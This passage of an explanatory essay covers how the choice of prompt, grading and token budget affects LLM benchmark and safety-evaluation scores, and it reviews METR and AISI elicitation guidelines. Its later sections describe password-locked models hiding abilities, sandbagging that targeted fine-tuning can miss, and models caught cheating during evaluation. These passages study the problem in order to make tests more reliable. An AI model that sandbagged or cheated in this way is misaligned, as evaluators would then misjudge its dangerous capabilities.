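*Beyond Prompt Engineering* describes a much larger experiment, with 12,000 instructions in 11 versions each, or 132,000 prompts. The versions were the original plus two each of paraphrases, changes of tone, additions of irrelevant background, vaguer instructions, and text with typing errors. One model answered all the prompts, and another scored the answers from 1 to 100.

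Instructions with higher average scores had a smaller spread across their 11 versions. The fitted line was

average score = 93.6 − 1.08 × standard deviation,

and it accounted for 70% of the variation in average scores. The paper calls this a scaling law, but it compares different instructions given to one model and says nothing about model size.

It also doesn't show that better wording causes stability. Easy tasks may get high, steady scores whatever the wording. Scores can't exceed 100, so averages near the top leave little room for variation. A single failure also changes both the average and the standard deviation. If ten versions score 90 and one scores 20, the average drops from 90 to about 84 and the standard deviation rises from 0 to about 21.

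The paper's second experiment is better evidence because it changed the prompts. A program added technical terms and explicit directions. For example, it turned "fix the code" into a request to debug the code according to syntax standards. The table compares the original and revised prompts on 2,000 samples for each kind of task.

| Task | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 77.2 → 83.2 | 13.0 → 7.7 |
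| Logic puzzles | 73.5 → 80.3 | 14.2 → 9.5 |
| Maths | 75.7 → 78.5 | 13.1 → 10.1 |
| Format conversion | 80.8 → 84.7 | 11.8 → 8.4 |
| Health | 83.5 → 81.5 | 8.7 → 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 78.9 → 72.6 | 9.1 → 4.3 |

The spread fell in all six areas. In health and creative writing the average fell too, so a ceiling effect can't explain the smaller spread there. More precise instructions apparently make this model's answers more uniform. But the judge rated the creative writing answers lower on average, probably because the instructions ruled out some of the best responses along with the worst.

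### What a low spread leaves open

A model can get nearly the same score with many different prompts and still do much better with another kind of prompt. When the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, Llama 2 70B scored between 16% and 18% on the 100 GSM8K questions with every one of the 60 opening messages. When the prompt did ask for reasoning, it scored between 62% and 70% with the same messages.

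The 60 messages differed in tone, in the role they gave the model and in how they described the task, but none of them got the model to work through the problem in steps. The narrow spread in their results showed that these differences hardly mattered, but not what would happen with a prompt that changed the method. Adding a hundred similar messages would have made the estimate of the spread more precise without bringing the evaluator any closer to 62%.

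A large spread in scores across prompts is more informative than a small one. If the spread is larger than sampling error and differences between runs can explain, at least one prompt does worse than another, and a score from that prompt is below what the model can reach. A small spread rules out large differences only among prompts similar to those tested.

The same caution applies when scores level off during prompt optimisation, which doesn't necessarily mean that the models have reached their limits. In Aali and colleagues' averages, optimisation raised scores with the reasoning template by only 0.1 points, but Qwen3 4B gained more on IFEval, a benchmark for following instructions. It scored 65.4% with the structured template, 75.3% once the template asked for reasoning, and 78.8% with MIPROv2's optimised prompt.

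## What a score from one prompt estimates

The third part of the broad claim is that a score from one default prompt underestimates capability. Whether it does depends on what the score is compared with, and there are at least four possible comparisons. Suppose a model scores 70% with a benchmark's default prompt.

| Quantity | Example | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Score under this prompt | 70% | Someone who will use exactly this prompt |
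| Average over reasonable prompts | 67% | A developer describing how the model does for ordinary users |
| Score a skilled user could reach | 78% | A company that will spend a week on its prompt |
| Best score any prompt could reach | At least 78% | Someone who wants to know the model's limit |

The 70% is a fair estimate of what the model scores with this prompt, give or take sampling error. It is 3 points too high as an estimate of the average and 8 points too low as an estimate of what a skilled user could get.

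The best possible score is the hardest to determine. Nobody can try every prompt, and without some restriction the best score is trivial, because a prompt could include the answer key. The average also requires an assumption about which prompts count as reasonable, and the skilled user's score requires assumptions about how much time and how many practice questions the user has.

*State of What Art?* argues that the purpose of a test should settle the choice. It recommends the average over paraphrases for developers presenting a new model, and the best paraphrase for someone building a single application. The choice can matter enormously. On a rhyming task, Falcon 7B and Vicuna 13B came first among 16 open models by their best paraphrase, with 74% each, but they averaged only 17% and 15%. For products in which users see and change the prompt, the paper suggests combining the two:

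combined score = best × (1 − (best − average)).

That gives Falcon 0.32 and Vicuna 0.30, so a high peak counts for much less if most wordings miss it.

### The underestimation argument, premise by premise

Spelled out, the argument that default prompts underestimate the strongest models most has four premises:

1. A model's capability is the best score it could reach with any prompt.
2. The default prompt is not the best one for the model.
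3. The gap between the two scores is large enough to matter.
4. The gap grows with the strength of the model.

The conclusion depends largely on the first premise's definition of capability as a maximum, since a default score can't exceed that maximum except by luck. If capability means the average over reasonable prompts, the conclusion no longer follows.

The default prompt is probably not the best one, since there are so many others. *State of What Art?* tested this with four OpenAI models on ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter. A search through about 175 paraphrases per task found wordings with which text-davinci-002 scored above 90% on eight of the ten. Across all four models, the original wording and the best paraphrase differed significantly in 26 of 40 model-task pairs. The maximum scores are probably a little too high, because the researchers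 used the same questions to choose the best of ten finalists and to calculate its final score.

The gap varies too much for a general rule. In the chess study, six optimisers found nothing better than the default prompt for one strong model but added 7.6 points for another.

The last premise is the one that makes the error worst for strong models. Write D for a model's default score and B for its best. The underestimate is B − D, and the difference between the underestimates for a strong and a weak model is

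(B_strong − B_weak) − (D_strong − D_weak).

The default prompt underestimates a strong model's lead over a weak one only if that lead is larger with the best prompts. Suppose the best prompts take the weak model from 40% to 50% and the strong one from 70% to 80%. The default underestimates both scores by 10 points, but the lead is 30 points either way. So even if every default score is too low, we need separate evidence that the lead grows with better prompts.

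That evidence is the same as the evidence on whether larger models gain more from prompting. It supports the premise for chain-of-thought examples on hard maths problems in 2022, but many later studies of reworded instructions do not. The premise must also eventually fail on any benchmark as default scores approach 100%.

### Defaults above and below the average

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, found that some default prompts give scores that are too low and others give scores that are too high. They studied embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Search engines use these models to match questions with documents. Many newer embedding models take a short instruction along with the text, and MTEB, a widely used benchmark collection, scores each model with one instruction per task.

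Kostiuk and Enevoldsen tested six models on 11 datasets. For each dataset, they had three language models write instructions like those a user might write, averaging about eight words. After removing near-duplicates, they had around 40 instructions per dataset and compared the resulting scores with the published ones.

The three BGE models had published scores far below most of the others on several tasks, probably because their default prompt was "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages:" on every task, including classifying tweets as positive or negative. Alibaba's Qwen3 embedding model had the opposite problem on a Wikipedia search task, where its default prompt gave an unusually good result. Overall, most models' published scores were above the median of their scores with the other prompts.

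MTEB lets developers supply their own prompts. A developer who reports the score from whichever prompt worked best during development will tend to publish a high score, even without meaning to mislead anyone. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers try several analyses and report the most favourable.

Their rankings changed most under conditions that no real leaderboard uses, with one model given its best prompt and the others their worst. Any of the six models could then come first. When the largest BGE model had its best prompt and the others kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. Across resampled tasks and prompts, however, its average rank improved only from 4.1 to 3.9.

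The largest of these models has 0.6 billion parameters, and none of them generates text, so none can reason in steps. We therefore can't infer from the study whether the error grows as chatbots become more capable. The study does show that a default score can overestimate typical performance.

The same is true of models that write text. In the OpenAI tests, the original instructions scored higher than the estimated average over paraphrases in 72.5% of cases, and by an average of 21 points for the oldest model, davinci. The same instructions can also favour one model over another. Among the open models, Alpaca 13B scored more than one standard deviation above its own average on seven of the ten language tasks, while MPT 7B scored below its average on nine.

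### Rankings from a single prompt

If every model lost the same number of points to a poor prompt, the ranking would survive. *State of What Art?* measured how well rankings agree across paraphrases with Kendall's W,

W = 12 Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n)),

where m wordings each rank n models, Rᵢ is the sum of model i's ranks and R̄ is the average of those sums. W is 1 if every wording gives the same order and 0 if the models' rank sums are all equal.

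W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the ten simple language tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 harder tasks from BIG-bench. On one of the harder tasks, the model T0pp ranked first with one wording and ninth with another. But out of thousands of pairs of wordings, this one produced the rankings that differed most, and each score came from at most 100 questions, so chance probably contributed to the difference.

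Some of the swings in score look like marking failures. In a task that asked which of two words rhymes with a third, replacing a comma in the prompt with a dash raised text-davinci-002's score from 6% to 73%. Guessing between the two words would score about 50%, so at 6% the marking program was probably rejecting answers for their format, or the model was giving a word other than the two options.

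Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that the way answers are marked explains much of the problem. They gave seven models 12 versions of each prompt and marked the results in two ways. The first used a fixed rule, which on multiple-choice tests meant taking the option the model gave the highest probability. In the second, Gemini 2.0 Flash read the model's written answer and decided whether it matched the correct one. The table shows the average rank correlation between prompts, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order under every prompt. The first three rows cover the same four open models, and the last covers all seven.

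| Test | Fixed rule | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The fixed rule for MATH already accepted equivalent ways of writing an answer, which is probably why using a judge made no difference there. On the multiple-choice tests, the comparison changes more than the marking, because a model that writes out its answer may also reason as it writes.

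Better marking did not fully remove the effect of wording. Human annotators checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each test. All 12 prompts led to the same verdict for 86% of the questions on ARC-Challenge, but only 52% on GPQA Diamond. These results are consistent with the low rank correlation that remained on GPQA even with a judge. An evaluator who sees rankings change with the prompt should check the marking first, because a default score can be too low even when the prompt is fine.

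### Estimating 100 prompts from a small budget

Testing with many prompts is expensive. MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, would require 1.4 million answers from each model for 100 prompts. Polo, Xu and colleagues, in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, describe a method called PromptEval that estimates all 100 scores from a small fraction of those answers. It works in four steps:

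1. Pick a sample of prompt-question pairs, spread so that every prompt and every question comes up about equally often, and have the model answer them.
2. Give each prompt i a quality θᵢ and each question j a difficulty βⱼ, and fit them to the answers with P(right) = σ(θᵢ − βⱼ), where σ turns log-odds into a probability.
3. Estimate each prompt's score by combining its real answers with predictions for the questions it hasn't tried.
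4. Sort the estimated scores to get the median, the top 5% and so on.

If Yᵢⱼ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and there are J questions, the estimate in the third step is

Ŝᵢ = (1/J) × (sum of Yᵢⱼ over tried questions + sum of σ(θᵢ − βⱼ) over untried ones).

The second step saves the money. Suppose two prompts each get six out of ten questions right, but one was tested on much harder questions. Their raw averages are equal, while the fitted model gives the prompt with the harder questions a higher quality score. It can estimate difficulty because the same questions also appear with other prompts. More elaborate versions also use the text of the prompts, so that results for one prompt help predict results for similar ones.

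Polo and colleagues had complete results for 15 open models on MMLU, so they could compare the estimates with the true scores. They estimated the distribution accurately from 2% of the full set of answers, which is as many as two ordinary single-prompt tests would need. The median was easier to estimate than the extremes. In the fitted equation, a better prompt raises the log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every question. That can't be exactly right, since rewording often helps on some questions and hurts on others, but the estimates of overall scores were still good.

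Polo and colleagues interpret the median score as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th as what a user who knows little about prompting would experience. The expert interpretation is the most doubtful, because the MMLU prompts differed in details such as separators and spacing, while an expert would try worked examples or a different method. PromptEval estimates scores only for the set of prompts it is given, and they acknowledge that choosing this set becomes the main difficulty.

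On MMLU as a whole, the choice among the 100 prompts made little difference, and Llama 3 70B came first with all of them. Within single subjects, the best and worst prompts were about 10 points apart for most models. Some of that gap is chance, because a subject has only about 250 questions on average and the gap is between the highest and lowest of 100 scores. Still, comparing models with one prompt seems much safer on a broad benchmark than on a narrow one.

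### Choosing a model after optimising its prompt

A company that will tune its prompt wants the model with the highest score after tuning, which may not be the one with the highest default score. Sadjoli and colleagues give this reason for optimising prompts separately for each model. Optimisation changed the ranking of their five models considerably, as it did on most of Aali and colleagues' benchmarks.

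The five models were hard to rank on GSM8K. Their default scores ranged from 80.7% to 85.0% on 300 questions, with a standard error of about 2 points each, so new questions could have changed the order even with the same prompt. The 8-billion-parameter model's rise from 81.3% to 93.0% is too large to be chance, but some of it came from answer format. The marking program took the last whole number in each reply as the answer, so when the model correctly worked out that Tom has 91 trees left "after 10 years", the program recorded 10. The optimised prompt told the model to put the final answer at the end.

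Several other results are less reliable:

- The task of turning requests into database queries had only 56 items. All of them were in the test set, including those that the optimiser had practised on.
- Two tests of a business chatbot had 61 and 74 items.
- The published MMLU scores are identical to the GSM8K scores in three of four columns, apparently by mistake. The MMLU scores as printed give a rank agreement of 0.20, but the paper reports 0.40.

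The models all date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model. The study is good evidence for tuning each candidate before choosing one, but we can't infer from it how often tuning would change the choice today.

### Why the best prompt looks better than it is

The highest score in a prompt search tends to be too high, because luck helps a prompt win. Suppose a researcher tests ten prompts, each with a true score of 80%, on 400 questions, so that each measured score has a standard error of 2 points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of the ten scores will be about 3 points too high on average (1.54 standard errors). This overestimate grows slowly with the number of prompts.

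| Equally good prompts tried | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 50 | 4.5 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |

*The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough formula for this excess, σ√(2 ln n), where σ is the standard error and n is the number of options. The formula overestimates the excess when n is small, giving 4.3 points for ten prompts instead of 3.1. The true excess is also smaller when all the prompts are tested on the same questions, because an unusually hard set lowers every score. If the shared questions account for half of the error variance, the excess for ten prompts falls from 3.1 to 2.2 points.

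Retesting the winner on new questions, as *State of What Art?* advises, brings its expected score back to 80%.

Usually some prompts really are better than others. Suppose the true scores of the ten prompts have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the measurement errors again have a standard deviation of 2. On average, the prompt that scores highest in the search will score 5.5 points above the average prompt there and 3.8 points above it in a retest. The prompt that is truly best is 4.6 points above average. The search therefore overestimates the best prompt's score by about 0.9 points, and the retest underestimates it by about 0.8 because the search sometimes picks the wrong prompt.

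This error can also distort comparisons between models. With 400 questions, picking the best of ten equally good prompts would add 3.8 points to the score of a model at 50% but only 1.7 to that of a model at 95%, because sampling error is smaller for scores near 100%. A study that skipped the retest could report that weaker models gain more from prompting when neither model had gained anything. A developer could also get a 5-point lead by chance alone if it tried 100 prompts on its own model and only the default on a rival's.

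### Choosing the best model and run for each question

Fowler and colleagues make a different comparison in a paper subtitled "Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance". They ran 21 models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks, without searching for better prompts, and then calculated how well a perfect chooser could do.

| What the chooser picks | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The best single model for each benchmark | 82.4% |
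| The best model for each question | 88.8% |
| The best answer from ten runs of every model | 95.2% |

The 88.8% includes a correction for the same kind of luck as in the prompt search, without which it would have been 89.4%.

The 82% in the subtitle is the share of errors removed, not a share of performance, and it depends on how it is averaged. Accuracy rises 12.8 points, from 82.4% to 95.2%, which removes 73% of the errors, but Fowler and colleagues calculated the reduction for each benchmark and averaged those. A rise from 97.4% to 100% on a set of Python problems therefore counts as a 100% reduction, while a rise from 35.8% to 77.5% on BigCodeBench counts as 65%.

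These figures measure what a collection of models could achieve if someone always knew which answer to keep, not how far a default prompt underestimates any one model. Reaching 95.2% requires a judge that is free and never wrong. For programming problems, a good set of automatic tests can come close to that. On a multiple-choice question, the judge would already have to know the answer, and ten random guesses among four options would include the right one 94% of the time.

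Using all ten runs of every model also raised the average cost from $0.17 to $9.34, even assuming the judge was free. Most of the researchers work at Martian, a company that develops software to send each request to the most suitable model, so they have a commercial interest in showing that switching between models brings large gains.

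## Single-prompt results in safety evaluations

Developers and government institutes test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. A developer may set a threshold in advance and promise stronger safeguards for any model that reaches it. A score below the threshold becomes a reason to release the model without those safeguards. But a low score may come from a weak model or a weak prompt, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

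High scores are easier to interpret than low ones, because a model that falls short of the threshold might still reach it with a better prompt. A model that reaches the threshold even with a poor prompt has the ability, unless it got lucky or had seen the answers in training. The decision depends on what a skilled and determined user could get the model to do, which results from a default prompt will usually underestimate.

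When a model is close to a safety threshold, a small underestimate of its capabilities, from prompting or anything else, can change the decision. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for catastrophic risks, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether its models could automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models in July 2026 were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

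### A fixed margin and a growing gain

Evaluators can allow for imperfect prompting by adding a safety margin to the measured score before comparing it with the threshold. Suppose a developer promises safeguards for any model that can solve 50% of a set of hacking tasks. Weeks of work on the prompt raise model A's score by 13 points, from 10% to 23%. The developer adopts a margin of 15 points and tests its next two models, B and C, with only the default prompt.

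| Model | Default score | Default plus margin | Score with a better prompt | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 25% | 23% | Below threshold, correct |
| B | 20% | 35% | 40% | Below threshold, correct |
| C | 30% | 45% | 54% | Below threshold, wrong |

The developer releases model C without safeguards, although a better prompt would have raised its score above 50%. C is no more responsive to prompting than A, because in this example the better prompt adds 1.0 to every model's log-odds. The gain grows from 13 to 24 points only because the default scores get farther from 0%.

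A margin in log-odds would avoid this mistake. With a margin of 1.1, the developer would clear only models that score below 25%, so C would not pass. The margin would still fail if later models responded more strongly to prompting. For example, the developer would clear a model that scored 24% by default, even if prompting added 1.5 in log-odds and raised its score to 59%.

The margin has to cover sampling error too. With 100 tasks, a score of 30% has a standard error of 4.6 points. But a very large margin imposes safeguards and delays on models that don't need them.

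Research on prompt wording doesn't show that gains generally grow with model strength. There is better evidence that limits on an agent's computation lower stronger models' scores more. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI on five benchmarks, with the same scaffold and prompts. They allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the usual limits. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably.

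The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where most of these researchers work, also estimates in *More compute, more capability* that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the strongest models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. This horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes 80% of the time. An evaluator with a threshold of 8 hours would clear such a model at the lower limit but not at the higher one.

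The fitted trend for models from the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, so the gap is widening in relative terms as well as in hours. AISI explains that longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest ones first. But on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on about 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. These results support enlarging the margin for limited computation as models improve, but they provide little evidence about the margin for wording.

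### METR's guidelines

Evaluators can work on the prompt and scaffold until they have removed the obvious obstacles, rather than rely on a margin alone. METR has published example guidelines for this, which are meant to produce a score that represents what a model could do with plausible improvements, without requiring the evaluator to make every improvement first.

METR gives three reasons for not testing a model exactly as it comes. Someone might modify an openly released or stolen model. If many people use a model, some will find better prompts. And a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the evaluation's particular tests while leaving most of its underlying ability intact.

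The procedure runs as follows:

1. Divide the tasks into a practice set and a test set. Evaluators improve the prompts, tools and scaffold on the practice set only.
2. Carry out basic elicitation. Train the model at least enough to follow instructions and use tools. Give it a command line, room to reason, and a way to handle tasks too long for its context window. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, use the best.
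3. Find the main causes of failure on the practice tasks, decide what kind of failure each is, and try to fix them.
4. Repeat this until no known spurious failures remain and the evaluators have dealt with every major type of failure, or at least the top five.
5. Run the test set, and write down why the model failed each task it failed. An outside reviewer can then check these explanations against the transcripts.

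The kind of failure determines how it counts in the final score.

| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: an easy fix would work on almost any task | A bug cuts off part of the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix it and rerun the task, patch it and continue, or count the task as a success |
| Real: there is no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Count it as a failure, after an honest attempt to fix such problems in practice |
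| Trade-off: a fix for this task might harm others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it in practice and count what remains as failure |

METR treats a failure as spurious if the model lacks a fact that one line in every prompt could supply, such as the current date or how its tools work, but as real if the model lacks a hint that only one task needs. Spurious failures in a model's behaviour should also recur, mostly in the same direction, and an attentive person without special expertise should be able to spot them. A model that always underestimates its task's difficulty fits this description, while one that sometimes underestimates and sometimes overestimates it doesn't.

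How evaluators treat refusals can change a score considerably. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 test tasks, refuses 12, and lacks the skill for the other 58. It scores 30% if evaluators count refusals as failures and 42% if they count them as successes. If they stop the model from refusing and rerun those 12 tasks, it might solve four and score 34%. Counting refusals as successes takes less work than rerunning the tasks and errs on the side of caution.

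Such failures occur in practice. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 agent test transcripts that found refusals and faulty tool use, neither of which is visible in a pass rate.

METR also lists warning signs. A much higher score on the practice tasks than on the test set suggests that the evaluators fitted the prompt too closely to the practice tasks. A low success rate on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. If repeated attempts at one task score 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, the task may be ambiguous or the scaffold may be crashing. METR also treats it as evidence that the evaluators are gaming the test if their choices about which runs to exclude or repeat significantly lower the total score.

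At the end of the evaluation, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the score greatly and that their safety margin is large enough. Ideally, another team later tries to beat the score.

METR calls its recommendations informed guesses because it had not run a full evaluation this way or tested whether the three kinds of failure behave as it expects. The weakest part of the guidelines is the distinction between spurious and real failures. In early 2022, a model that got 18% of arithmetic word problems right would have seemed to lack the skill, until Kojima and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt and it got 79%. Evaluators following the guidelines would catch that case because they have to give the model room to reason, but they can't catch a spurious failure if nobody has discovered its easy fix yet.

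METR's own measurements follow the same outline. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small practice set, then run the model six times on each task in a larger test set. They then check for cheating and whether the model had enough tokens. The six runs measure how much results vary with the same setup, but not how much they would vary with another prompt. The estimate still depends on the evaluators having chosen a good setup.

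Better elicitation also can't help when the test is too easy. METR warns that the tasks behind those measurements give unreliable estimates above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

### The AI Security Institute's protocol

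The UK AI Security Institute treats elicitation as an experiment. Its checklist calls for a suitable baseline, an analysis chosen in advance, a pilot study, and precautions against test data leaking into practice. It also covers finding and fixing obvious failures, checking that the model uses its tools properly, and trying the prompting techniques that might help, including chain of thought. Researchers report both the techniques that worked and those that failed, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures.

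The protocol also links elicitation to who might misuse the model. Malicious users differ in prompting skill, subject knowledge, and the computing power they can afford. A lone amateur may try a few prompts and be unable to recognise a good answer, while a well-funded group can run several copies of a model that criticise one another. An evaluator can therefore set a different amount of elicitation for each kind of user instead of looking for one best score.

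In the research that the institute cites, elicitation helped as much as five to twenty times more training compute would, which gives an idea of how large a margin may need to be. If every tenfold increase in compute adds 1.0 to the log-odds of success, gains of that size would add between 0.7 and 1.3. They would raise a model's success rate from 30% to between 46% and 61%, so the model could end up on either side of a 50% threshold. But an evaluator can't use this range directly as a margin for prompt wording, because the gains don't come from prompts alone and the effect of extra compute varies greatly between tests.

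### Abilities that prompts may not reach

Researchers usually can't check whether elicitation has found everything a model can do, because they don't know the full extent of its abilities. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) avoids this problem by using models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. The researchers know what each model can do with the password, so they can measure how much of that ability an elicitation technique recovers without it.

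Some models had ordinary password training, and others had a new kind of training designed to make the hidden ability harder to recover. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability in both groups. Steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning, which further trains the model's parameters, recovered the ability in the models with the new training. The paper recommends fine-tuning where possible, and its results suggest that combining techniques helps.

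Researchers had trained these models to underperform. Abilities might be easier or harder to elicit from a model that underperforms for some other reason. Still, the programming result shows that a series of prompts can fail to elicit an ability the model has.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains when a test result can serve as an upper limit on what a model will do. It distinguishes two ways a model could be more dangerous than its test score suggests: a person may get better performance from it than the evaluators did, or the model may perform better in real use than in the test.

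To assess the danger of people misusing a model, evaluators need a red team, a group that plays the attackers, with at least as much skill and effort as the real ones. A hundred full-time contractors may well outmatch lone terrorists, but they can't find all the better prompting and training methods that others will publish in the coming years. If the model stays secure on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the tests as methods improve and respond to what it finds, but it can't withdraw the model's parameters once it has released them.

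The danger from the model itself includes sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. According to Redwood Research, prompting is enough if evaluators have a version of the model trained to help with any request, so that it no longer refuses or holds back on dangerous tasks, and if they have separate evidence that it isn't sandbagging. That evidence could include the model's failure to think of sandbagging strategies when asked, scores that follow the trend of earlier models, and results that worsen in the usual way as tasks get harder.

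If the evaluators can't rule out sandbagging, they have to fine-tune the model on tasks like the dangerous one. That works only if the model also underperforms on the training tasks, the training penalises it for doing so, and the training removes the behaviour. Suppose developers have ten dangerous tasks and use five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags only on the task of secretly cooperating with another AI, and that task is in the test half, the training never penalises the sandbagging.

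Another weakness of fine-tuning on human demonstrations is that a model's best methods may differ from those of humans. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did, so a model trained to copy the experts might perform below its ability.

Redwood Research's author thought that models at the time were incapable of targeted sandbagging. Evaluators need to check this again for each new model. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes such a check on OpenAI's GPT-5, in which an AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and it caught many cases of cheating. METR gained further confidence from OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the measurements could be misleading.

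### Whether much remains to elicit

Researchers disagree about how large the remaining gap is between models' measured and actual abilities. In a forum debate in 2025, one writer argued that companies move on to the next model before they have explored the current one. People were still discovering abilities in GPT-3 long after its release. If the same is true of newer models, a model may pass a danger threshold well before any test detects it.

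Others replied that little remained to elicit from current models. They argued that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, had already drawn out most of the capability that was easy to reach, so the gap had stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4. One participant noted that Claude Opus 4 solved 67% of a set of software problems with little more than a command line, compared with 74% in a better scaffold. Another suggested asking whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could, with maximum elicitation, match current ones.

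The sceptics' strongest argument concerned tasks like those in training. One sceptic allowed that a sizeable gap might remain on messy work whose results are hard to check, and that moderate effort might make models considerably more helpful to someone building a biological weapon. The same sceptic allowed that very heavy use of computation might make abilities available 6 to 12 months earlier, at a high price. These exceptions cover much of what safety evaluators test.

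Results from 2026 give some support to both sides. Optimised wording often adds little on familiar tasks. But on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, a different scaffold raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 63% to 99%, so reinforcement learning had not made that model insensitive to its scaffold. For a new kind of task, it is safest to assume that the gap between a single-prompt score and what the model can do is unknown until someone has tried to raise the score.

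### What published tests leave out

Readers can only judge whether a score is too low if they know how the evaluators obtained it. Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 academic papers that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education and science. Of the full texts on reasoning models, 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on or off, compared with only 2.2% of the abstracts. That setting changed GPT-5.4's results by 13 points in tests by Preet and colleagues, so readers of most of these papers can't tell whether a poor result reflects the model or its reasoning setting.

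Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the test, and an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, not about the models tested. The median paper used models about 10 points behind the best available at the time on a capability index. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are about 8 points apart on that index. The gap was only 3.5 points among the 746 papers that gave a test date and used a model with an index score, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

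The audit covers applied research, and safety institutes may report their methods better. It doesn't show that missing details changed any result. But policymakers may cite the audited papers as evidence of what AI can't do. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist that they want journals to enforce and funders to require.

### Reporting with only a few prompts

An evaluator who can run only three or four prompts should choose ones that differ in method, because paraphrases of the default would mostly measure prompt sensitivity. A better set is the default, a prompt that asks for reasoning or uses a higher effort setting, and one with worked examples or clearer directions for using the tools. If the model clearly passes the threshold with any of these, and hasn't memorised the answers, the evaluator can stop. Otherwise, the rest of the budget is best spent on reading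 failures and running the best prompt on new tasks.

Success rates also depend on the token budget. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points to success rates on its hacking tasks. If evaluators set a generous limit and record how many tokens the model had used when it solved each task, one set of runs gives the success rate at every smaller limit. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the full curve of success rate against budget and comparing generations of models at equal budgets. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the final score is only a lower bound.

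A report that others can use should contain at least:

- the exact model version, test date, prompts, reasoning setting, tools and token limit
- the score and standard error for every prompt tried, including the ones that did badly
- how the evaluator chose the best prompt, and its score on tasks that played no part in the choice
- the number of spurious failures, and what the score would be if they counted as successes
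- the safety margin, the evidence for its size, and the kind of user it is meant to cover

Suppose the developer in the earlier example had tested model C this way on 200 new tasks. The default prompt scores 30%, and the best of three prompts scores 38%, or 76 tasks. The evaluators read the 124 failures and find that 12 were refusals or broken tools. Counting those as successes gives 44%, with a 95% confidence interval that reaches about 51%. Under the old method, the default score plus a margin of 15 points came to 45%, which was low enough to clear the model. With the fuller results, the evaluators can report that the model can solve about 38% of the tasks, but they can't rule out 50%, even before adding a margin for untried prompts.
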